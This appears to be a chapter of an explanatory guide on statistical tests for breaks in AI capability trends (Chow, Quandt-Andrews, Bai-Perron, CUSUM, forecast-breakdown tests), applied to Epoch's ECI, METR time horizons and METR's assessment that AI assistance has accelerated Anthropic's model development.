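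The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then fits separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would give. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the statistic as

F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2k)]

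RSS is the residual sum of squares (the total of the squared gaps) around the single line, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. There are n scores, and each line has k parameters, here an intercept and a slope.

For example, of the 18 record ECI scores from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, five are from models released before September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared, and 13 are from models released from then on. One line through all 18 scores leaves an RSS of 166.7. Separate lines for the two periods leave 4.6 and 14.7, or 19.3 together. The top of the fraction is (166.7 − 19.3) / 2 = 73.7 and the bottom is 19.3 / 14 = 1.38, so F is about 53. If one line held throughout, F with 2 and 14 degrees of freedom would exceed 3.74 by chance 5% of the time, and would reach 53 about once in 3.6 million times.

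That probability assumes independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance in both periods. The variances look similar, at 1.5 before the break and 1.3 after it, but independence is more doubtful.

A large F also does not show whether the level or the slope changed. Forcing the two lines to share a slope, while allowing a jump between them, raises the combined RSS from 19.3 to 132.7. The change in slope therefore explains most of the improvement in fit.

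Like the line from June 2024, this result depends heavily on GPT-4's score. Without that score, F falls from 53 to 7.1. This still exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.81, but the probability of getting an F this large by chance rises to 0.8%. A test on so few scores should always include a check that leaves out each score in turn.

### A break at an unknown date

The calculation above assumes that September 2024 was chosen without looking at the scores. If the forecaster picked it because the plot bends there, the ordinary critical value is too low. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute F for every possible date and take the largest, and Donald Andrews worked out general critical values for that maximum in 1993.

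| Last model before the break | F, all 18 scores | F without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.5 | 7.1 |
| o1-mini | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| o1 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 1.2 | 5.6 |

Later dates all give values below 5. F is largest for September 2024 in both columns, but without GPT-4 it is nearly as large for several other dates.

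A test that uses the largest of many F statistics needs a higher critical value, because the largest is often large by chance. For a single coefficient, Zivot gives a 5% critical value of 8.85 for the largest statistic, compared with 3.84 when the break date is known in advance. Andrews recommended leaving out break dates in the first and last 15% of the data, where one of the two lines would be fitted to very few points.

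His critical values apply to long series whose explanatory variable does not trend, but a calendar date does. A cruder correction avoids this problem. If a forecaster tries 13 dates, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 13 times the chance for one date. For all 18 scores, the probability rises from 1 in 3.6 million to less than 1 in 250,000, so the break remains clear. Without GPT-4, there are 12 possible dates and the bound is about 10%, so the evidence for a break at an unspecified date falls short of the usual 5% standard.

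Tables made for long series can also give misleading results for short ones. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tests a seven-parameter model of quarterly US output from 1960 to 2011, and the largest test statistic is 27. The standard table gives this a probability of 0.8%. Hansen then uses a bootstrap, which simulates many series with no break and counts how often they produce a statistic that large. The probability rises to 10.6%, and the finding is no longer significant. That series had about 200 observations, more than ten times the number of ECI records.

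### More than one break

A test for a single break can fail to detect a change when there are two breaks. If progress sped up for a year and then returned to its old pace, any single split would put fast and slow periods on the same side, and the lines fitted to the two sides might look alike. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe how the power of single-break tests can fall sharply in such cases.

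In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method for finding several breaks. For each number of breaks, it finds the set of dates that gives the smallest total RSS. Trying every combination separately would take too long with many observations, but n observations contain only n(n + 1)/2 possible segments (171 for 18 scores), so the method can calculate each segment's RSS once and reuse it.

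To choose the number of breaks, a forecaster can start with one and test each segment for another, stopping when no further break is significant. Casini and Perron warn that this procedure sometimes stops too early. They recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against that of any number up to a limit, such as five, before choosing the number.

After the split at September 2024, the largest F within the 13 reasoning models is 3.8, for a break between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025. This is below even the ordinary critical value for a known date, 4.26, so the records up to June 2026 give no good evidence of a second break. With 13 scores, though, the test would detect only a large break.

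The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offers another way to choose. It adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly the curve fits:

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + p log n

Here p is the number of parameters, and the curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. One line through the 18 scores has two parameters and a BIC of 45.9. Two lines have five parameters, counting the unknown date of the break, and a BIC of 15.7. Adding the break therefore lowers the BIC by 30, but only by 4 if GPT-4 is left out.

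BIC can compare curves of different shapes, which Chow's test can't do unless one curve is a special case of the other. However, BIC doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, the sequence of tests estimated the number of breaks better than criteria like BIC did.

### Monitoring as scores arrive

These tests look back over a finished series. A forecaster who wants a warning as soon as possible can instead accumulate the errors of successive forecasts, as Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed in 1975. Before each new score, the forecaster refits the line to all earlier scores and predicts the next one. The prediction error, divided by a factor for how uncertain the line is at that date, is called a recursive residual:

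w = (y − ŷ) / √(1 + 1/m + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here m is the number of earlier scores, and x̄ and Sxx are the average and spread of their dates. If the line is stable, positive and negative residuals should roughly cancel, so their cumulative sum, or CUSUM, stays near zero. A sum that drifts past a limit is evidence that the line has changed.

For N residuals, the usual 5% limit after the r-th residual is 0.948σ(√N + 2r/√N), where σ is the typical error. The 18 ECI records give 16 residuals, because the first two scores are needed to draw a line. The table uses σ = 3.23, from the single line through all 18 records.

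| Model | Recursive residual | Running total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.7 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6 | 3.5 | 16.8 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| o1 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 25.9 | 23.0 |

The total crosses the limit at o3 in April 2025, seven months after the first reasoning model. The delay comes partly from σ, which the break inflated. The first five scores alone give a σ of 1.24, and with that value the total crosses the limit at o1-mini. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had only this smaller estimate, but an estimate from five scores is unreliable, and using it would cause more false alarms than the nominal 5%.

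The limit also assumes that the forecaster knows N in advance. A forecaster who plans to keep watching indefinitely needs a wider limit, because a stable series will eventually cross any fixed-sample limit.

Zivot describes the CUSUM as essentially a test for a change in the intercept. It can miss a change in slope if the resulting errors fall on both sides of the line and cancel. A companion test that adds up squared residuals detects changes in the size of the errors.

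### When a forecast fails

A single new score can also count against a curve, if it falls outside the range the curve allowed for. For a straight line, the prediction interval at date x₀ is

ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

where s is the typical gap around the line and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The 1 under the root covers the scatter of the new score, 1/n covers error in the line's level, and the last term covers error in its slope. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data.

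For the 13 reasoning models, s is 1.16 points. On 9 November 2026 the line gives 167.9, and the root is √(1 + 0.077 + 0.408) = 1.22. With 11 degrees of freedom, t is 2.20 for a 95% interval, so the interval runs from 164.8 to 171.0. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is well outside the interval and 4.3 standard errors above the forecast. If the line still holds, a gap that large should occur about once in 800 times.

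Epoch AI's 90% band is wider than the simple interval because Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, which accounts for uncertainty in the scores. The simple interval treats every score as exact and ignores the November change of score vintage. If that change inflated Fable 5.2's score by three points, the amount Astra's score rose, the comparable figure is 171, at the edge of the simple interval.

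Forecasters who check every release against a curve should expect some scores to miss, even if the curve never changes. With ten independent scores, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside a 95% interval. Forecasters also can't tell from one surprising score whether it reflects a single exceptional model or a lasting change of pace.

Chow's forecast test judges several new scores together. It compares the RSS of a line fitted to the early scores with the RSS of a line fitted to everything:

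F = [(RSS_all − RSS_early) / n₂] / [RSS_early / (n₁ − k)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of early and new scores. The line from August 2025 has an RSS of 4.9 on its six scores, and adding the next seven raises it to 14.7. F is then (9.8 / 7) / (4.9 / 4), or 1.1, far below the critical value of 6.1. The line passes, but with only six early scores, a line with considerably larger errors would also have passed.

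Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, built a more general test around the idea that a reliable model should forecast about as well as its past fit suggests. They define the surprise loss of a forecast as its loss, such as the squared error, minus the average loss on the data used for fitting. The test statistic is

√n₂ × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

where σ̂ is an estimate of how much the numerator would vary by chance. A value above 1.645 signals a forecast breakdown at the 5% level.

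For the August 2025 line, the average squared error is 0.82 for the six fitted scores and 1.48 for the seven forecasts. The average surprise loss is therefore 0.66 and the statistic is about 0.8, which gives no sign of a breakdown. Adding Fable 5.2, whose squared error is about 37, raises the average surprise loss to 5.1 but the statistic only to 1.0, because the error also increases σ̂, which largely offsets its effect. The test suits long series with many poor forecasts. It can't confirm a breakdown from one score, even one outside the prediction interval.

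Some surprise loss is expected even without a breakdown. Least squares chooses the curve that makes past errors as small as possible, so new errors are larger on average. Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction for this overfitting. A breakdown can also occur because the scatter around the curve has grown, even if the curve itself hasn't moved. In that case the forecaster should keep the curve and widen the interval.

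A fixed curve has its clearest statistical advantage in detecting breaks. Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, recommend a fixed fit for this purpose, even though expanding and rolling fits usually forecast better after a break. OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, scored 16.6 points above the line fixed in June 2024 but only 2.5 points above an expanding fit on all earlier records. A forecaster can use both curves, the old one to detect breaks and the updated one to make forecasts.

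Perron and Yamamoto also criticise Giacomini and Rossi's test for depending on where the analyst divides the data. If the break comes well before or after that point, one side contains both good and bad forecasts, and the test loses power. When there are several breaks, a larger change can even make the test less likely to detect them. They propose repeating the test over a range of dividing dates, looking for a further change among the forecast errors each time, and comparing the largest result with a higher critical value.

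### Comparing rival curves

Rejecting a straight line does not identify what should replace it. Choosing the curve that fits past data best invites overfitting.

The six reasoning models up to GPT-5 show that a curve can fit past scores better and still forecast worse. A straight line leaves an RSS of 4.9, and a quadratic, which has one more parameter, lowers it to 3.5. The quadratic bends downwards because o1 scored high early in the series. It peaks in April 2026 and gives 152.5 for Claude Fable 5, ten points too low, while the straight line missed by 0.4. Choosing the curve by BIC would not have prevented the mistake, because with six scores the quadratic's BIC is lower by 0.3.

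An out-of-sample comparison tests how well each curve predicts scores that were not used to fit it. The forecaster goes back to an early forecast origin, fits every candidate curve using only the scores available then, and records how far each curve misses the later scores. The forecaster then moves the origin forward by one score and repeats the process. The best curve is the one with the smallest typical error over all origins.

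Epoch AI followed this procedure for its April 2026 report, comparing eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. For the ECI, the first forecast origin was June 2024. Epoch AI measured errors at the next release and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month error as its main measure before comparing the curves. An analyst who chose the horizon after the comparison could pick whichever one favoured a preferred curve. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with observations removed, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats.

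The method is less reliable for short series because the forecasts overlap. Forecasts from neighbouring origins use mostly the same data, and many are tested against the same later score. A single exceptional model can therefore determine the result of a comparison, even one that includes dozens of forecasts. Comparing curves on past scores also favours those that predicted well after the last break in the trend, and they may not do so after the next one.

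### Why AI scores are hard to test

The number of scores limits every method above. The largest-F test leaves out the first and last 15% of the records, which for 18 records means at least three scores on each side of a break. It therefore can't find a break after March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. The most recent scores matter most for a forecast, and in 2003 Andrews designed a separate test for them that compares the last few errors with every earlier run of the same length. With three new scores and ten old ones, the test has only eight earlier runs to compare, too few to establish a 5% false-alarm rate.

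Record scores are not independent either, because each must exceed the one before and several come from closely related models, such as o3 and o3-pro. If the errors of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.5, a long series contains only about as much information on its average level as an independent series one-third as long. Standard corrections estimate the correlation from the data, but 13 scores are too few for that. Casini and Perron note that strongly correlated errors can distort the tests' false-alarm rates.

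Using only record scores also makes slowdowns harder to detect than accelerations, because a stall adds no new records. A forecaster can avoid this by noting the best score so far on fixed dates, such as the first of each month. But most of these values repeat earlier ones, so they are not independent evidence.

It is safer to treat a break date as unknown, and use the higher critical value, unless someone named the date before seeing the results. OpenAI's release of o1-mini has a known date, but analysts test that date rather than those of other product launches partly because scores rose afterwards.

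Measurement errors are also correlated, because a misjudged benchmark can shift the scores of every model tested on it in the same direction. Models from the same period tend to be tested on the same benchmarks, so a shared error can look like a jump between periods. Changing only GPT-4's score, to the later estimate of 122, lowers the Chow F from 53 to about 36. The best safeguard is to repeat the whole test on each resampled version of the index and report how often the break still appears.

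A statistically significant break may still be too small for refitting to help. Boot and Pick (2017) designed a test for whether allowing for a break would improve forecasts.

### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data, in which they knew the true date of the change, to estimate how long it takes to detect an acceleration. In a typical run, they simulated 600 AI models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty. Capability grew steadily until the start of 2027 and then at least twice as fast. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the most capable models, and declared an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded a set multiple of the slope before it.

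A doubling of the pace was detected within two to three months when it affected all models and noise was moderate. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a minority did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

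The delay of two to three months is plausible for the ECI. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, scores would be 3.5 points above the old line after three months, about three times the usual scatter. But the simulation had 60 models a year with independent errors, while the real index had only 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months.

Detecting accelerations this quickly also meant raising many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose the method never misses a real acceleration, and a forecaster initially thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated. An alarm raises that probability only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. Ho and colleagues call their procedure ad hoc and recommend using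 it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real acceleration.

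## What the tests have found on AI progress

Analysts have reported two recent accelerations in AI progress. The first came in 2024, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, and appears in several measures. The second began in late 2025, and the main evidence for it is one company's internal scores. In February 2026, however, three academics argued that progress might soon level off.

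### The acceleration of 2024

Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the 17 models that had set a record on the ECI since December 2021. It tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest residual sum of squares. Progress averaged 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

Epoch AI then compared this bent line with a single straight one by BIC. The bent line scored better by 3.4, which corresponds to odds of nearly 6 to 1. It also scored better in about 80% of 2,000 random resamples of the records. That is fair support for a break, but the other 20% suggest that the result depends on a few models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

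The 90% interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the fit requires the lines to meet at the break and so cannot show a jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and these are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024. Extended backwards, they meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

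A dating error probably also moved the estimate earlier. The data behind the April date include a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Epoch AI's September 2026 data list two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from September with a score of 132.7. The first analysis therefore seems to have paired the later version's score with the earlier version's date.

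The slope before the break, 8.3 points a year, is also less reliable than it looks, because it averages a short, poorly measured jump with a longer period of slower growth. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the record rose 14.6 points, from DeepMind's Gopher to GPT-3.5, but some of those early scores have intervals about 30 points wide. Over the next 26 months, up to GPT-4o, the record rose 9.7 points, or 4.5 a year.

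### The same break in METR's data

Epoch AI fitted METR's time horizons in the same way and found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, beginning in October 2024. It published the time horizons it used, all from METR's original task suite, so anyone can apply the BIC comparison to them. The table compares one line through the logarithms of the record time horizons with two separate lines, split at September 2024.

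| Record models included | Number | BIC advantage of two lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 | 5.8 |
| The same, leaving out GPT-4 | 12 | −2.4 |
| GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the doubling time falls from 258 days before the split to 136 days after it, and the fit with a break has a better BIC than a single line. Without GPT-4, only two models remain before the split, and the single line has the better BIC. Adding GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 makes the two fits score almost equally, because GPT-3.5 lies far below any line through its neighbours. An acceleration therefore fitted METR's data up to November 2025 well, but the data gave little independent evidence of one.

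### Reasoning models and the rest

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI split the models by type instead of by date. It treated every model up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven named ones, and every later model as reasoning. This split gives the rates used in earlier sections, which are 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, based on 10 record models, and 14 points a year for reasoning models, based on 13.

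Most of that difference in slope comes from including GPT-4. The next record came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher, which flattens the non-reasoning line. A line through the other nine non-reasoning records, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, rises 10.8 points a year. So during 2024, models without reasoning improved at three-quarters of the reasoning models' pace.

The evidence that reasoning training gave a one-time gain of about five points is stronger than the evidence that it doubled the rate of progress. In September 2024 the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, and leaving out GPT-4 changes this only to 4.9. The doubling depends on how much weight a forecaster gives to the slow period from 2022 to early 2024.

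### Eight curves on four measures

These fits all describe past data. In an April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI instead tested how well eight curves predicted later data, using the expanding-window method and six-month errors described in the previous section. The table lists the curves.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | Constant within each type |
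| Bent line | At most one bend, if BIC favours it | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c log t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

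Epoch AI fitted the curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It prepared each data set in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. In one, it kept only record-setting models, and in another it kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the other two, it used daily values of the record, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

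On the first three measures, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models showed a jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

The comparison is the best evidence for the 2024 acceleration because it tested curves against later scores, but the choice of the winning curve relied partly on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI test begins, could not have known that reasoning models would need their own line. The test rejects a constant pace since 2023, but several curves with rising slopes predicted nearly as well on each measure, so it doesn't show which one best describes the change. It is therefore little help in choosing between a straight line and a hyperbola for a 2028 forecast.

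The three measures that agree also overlap. METR's results are an input to the ECI, and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Together they are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, but weaker than three independent measures would be.

### The forecast of a plateau

All but the first of those eight curves allow progress to speed up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data suit a curve that levels off about equally well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025:

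h(t) = γ / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/d))

Here γ is the ceiling, d is the doubling time early in the curve, and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. They wrote the same curve with other symbols. They estimated t₀ at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. METR had also tried a sigmoid but placed the inflection far in the future.

Long before t₀, the second term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly the exponential γ · 2^((t − t₀)/d). Data from this period determine d and the height of the curve, but not γ and t₀ separately, because a higher ceiling γ with a later inflection t₀ gives almost the same early values. The table uses a doubling time d of seven months.

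| Date relative to the inflection | Sigmoid as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|
| 35 months before | 97% |
| 21 months before | 89% |
| 7 months before | 67% |
| At the inflection | 50% |
| 14 months after | 20% |

METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 in the original suite runs from 67 to 271 minutes, a factor of two on either side of the estimate. That interval is too wide to detect a shortfall of 11%, or even 33%, in one model's time horizon. Only models released near or after the inflection can be used to distinguish the two curves.

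Differences in how the curves are fitted probably also explain much of the disagreement over the inflection. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts as much for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. On that scale, doubling GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds adds almost nothing to the total error, and the few newest models determine the curve's shape.

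Their second model separates base capability from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

The terms for base capability (b) and reasoning (r) are both sigmoids, and r applies only to reasoning models. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, the exponential trend continued through 2024 only because reasoning arrived as gains from base models were running out, and it would need another breakthrough of similar size to keep going.

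Ge and colleagues compared the fits by mean squared error, whose square root gives the typical miss.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, sigmoid | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, spline | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

This table is weak evidence for a plateau. The two-part exponential can closely match METR's simple exponential when γ₂ is tiny, yet its error is more than eight times as large. The ranking must therefore reflect both the shape of each curve and the quantity each fit minimised. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also acknowledge that their models have more parameters and that they judged every fit on the data used to make it. They describe the plateau as a plausible alternative and recommend checking it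 against later models.

The single sigmoid has fitted later models poorly. It places the inflection, where a sigmoid reaches half its ceiling, in June 2025. The leading time horizon was then about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the newest model in the fit, and METR measured its time horizon at 289 minutes on the same task suite, though the interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes still allowed a value under the ceiling.

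Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's David Rein stressed how noisy such results are, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, but the bottom of the 95% interval is still 5.3 hours. The revised suite lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the 200-minute ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.2 hours, so even the bottom of the interval is roughly at the ceiling.

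The two-part model takes longer to fail because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 212-day doubling time gives a time horizon of about five hours on that date. Both sigmoids have passed their halfway points by then, so each can at most double. The projection can therefore at most quadruple, which puts its ceiling below about 20 hours. The forecast was already too low in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Kinniment and colleagues later measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, and at that rate the leading model would have passed 20 hours within three months of Opus 4.6.

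The record ECI score rose by more than eight points between June and November 2026, even after subtracting the three points that the change of score vintage might account for. A plateau had seemed possible for a while that summer, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored 161.1 and 161.6, slightly below the record that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

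A milder forecast of slowing has not come true yet either. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending and its share could not keep rising as fast. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year.

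These results don't show that growth will stay exponential. The exponential curve that Ge and colleagues criticised, which doubles every seven months, has also failed, because growth has been faster than it predicted. But they are still right that data from before an inflection point can't show when it will come.

### Mythos and the choice of break point

Anthropic's figures first drew attention to the second acceleration. The company keeps an internal version of the ECI, which METR calls AECI. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

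Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting two joined lines to its models' scores and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the spring of 2026, it reported a ratio of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the lines join. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the earlier line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released at about the same time, scored only 1.0 point above it.

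A simplified calculation shows how one score can produce such different ratios. Suppose the old line rises b points a year, and a new line leaves it at the break and passes exactly through a model g points above it, T years later. The slope ratio is then

1 + g / (bT)

With g = 5.8 and b = 15, a break about five and a half months before Mythos gives a ratio of 1.86, and a break six weeks before gives 4.28. The score is the same in both cases, but the later break assumes that Anthropic made the extra gain in less time. Anthropic's fits used more models, but a late break leaves few of them on the steep side, so a single model can determine the ratio.

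The gap between the two models makes it hard to establish a lasting change of pace from these scores. At 15 points a year, Mythos was almost five months ahead of the old line and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead. Mythos might have been a much larger model that gave a one-time gain, with the underlying pace unchanged. Or Opus 4.7 might have been a smaller model whose score is weak evidence about Anthropic's frontier. Testing for a lasting change required more scores, including those of models that Anthropic had not released.

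### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

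AECI's slope rises from 15 points a year before October 2025 to 29 after it, in a fit that includes internal models and places a break in that month, according to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). The ratio of the two slopes is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers chance error within one analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so a defensible analysis could find almost no acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.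 METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The table shows linear fits to the Anthropic models that scored higher than every earlier Anthropic model in the September 2026 data.

| Anthropic's record models | Number | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Feb 2024 to Sep 2025) | 7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 (Nov 2025 to May 2026) | 4 | 14.3 |
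| The same four and Claude Fable 5 (Nov 2025 to Jun 2026) | 5 | 18.5 |

Up to May 2026, the public Opus models improved at almost the old pace. Adding Fable 5 raises the slope to 1.4 times the old one, but with five scores the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. Fable 5.2's later score strengthens the evidence for faster progress. Anthropic's best public score rose 24 points in the 50 weeks after Opus 4.5, which is 25 points a year, or 22 if three of those points came from the change in score vintage. Those rates are 1.9 and 1.7 times the old slope, close to METR's estimate, but they are based on only two models.

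The internal models matter because they fill in the gaps between public releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the pace of progress, but argues that the internal scores rule this out. The internal scores raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

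dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found a compromise that also fits well: a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, part of the measured doubling was a one-time gain. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them. If they are versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay suspects, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

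### How much of it AI caused

A change in slope does not by itself show what caused it. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would be about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. METR is confident that faster growth in compute is not the explanation. However, PyTorchKR reports that partway through the assessment, Anthropic removed a planned check of how it allocates compute.

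The rival explanation, covered in an earlier section, is that Anthropic turned to large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist, who proposed it, adds that nobody credited AI assistance for the similar speed-up at OpenAI in 2024, because coding agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist also argues that if reasoning training and AI assistance had each doubled the pace of progress, some developer should by now be moving at four times its original pace, but each company's pace has only about doubled.

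METR's view partly overlaps with this one, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Its 80% refers to the pace a year later, so both accounts could be partly right. A new training method could have raised the pace, with AI assistance then sustaining it as the gains from that method shrank, but the public scores are not enough to tell these stages apart.

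Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's explanation would require. If compute provides a share c of the old pace and keeps growing as before, then doubling the total pace means multiplying algorithmic progress by

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

Ho and colleagues' figures give a c of 0.46 and a factor of 2.9, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally and enter as square roots. If only labour increases, it must then rise by the square of that factor, or 4-fold to 9-fold. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10-fold.

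Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. This estimate is consistent with METR's explanation but does not confirm it, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and the calculation assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, among other material. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement more than is desirable. An outsider can check the rough size of the acceleration against public scores but has to take the attribution largely on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for such acceleration by July.

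### One developer and the whole frontier

The 2024 acceleration has broader support than the later one. It appears in public scores, in measures from two organisations, and in a test on data that was not used to fit the curves. The size of the change in slope is less certain than the change itself. The estimate of 1.9 for 2025 to 2026 comes from one developer's index, built mostly from benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers.

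A forecaster also can't apply one company's slope to the industry's record. Whichever company leads sets the record, so the record can start rising faster even if no company changes pace. For example, if one company gains 10 points a year and another, starting 10 points behind, gains 15, the record rises by 10 points a year for two years and by 15 a year after that.

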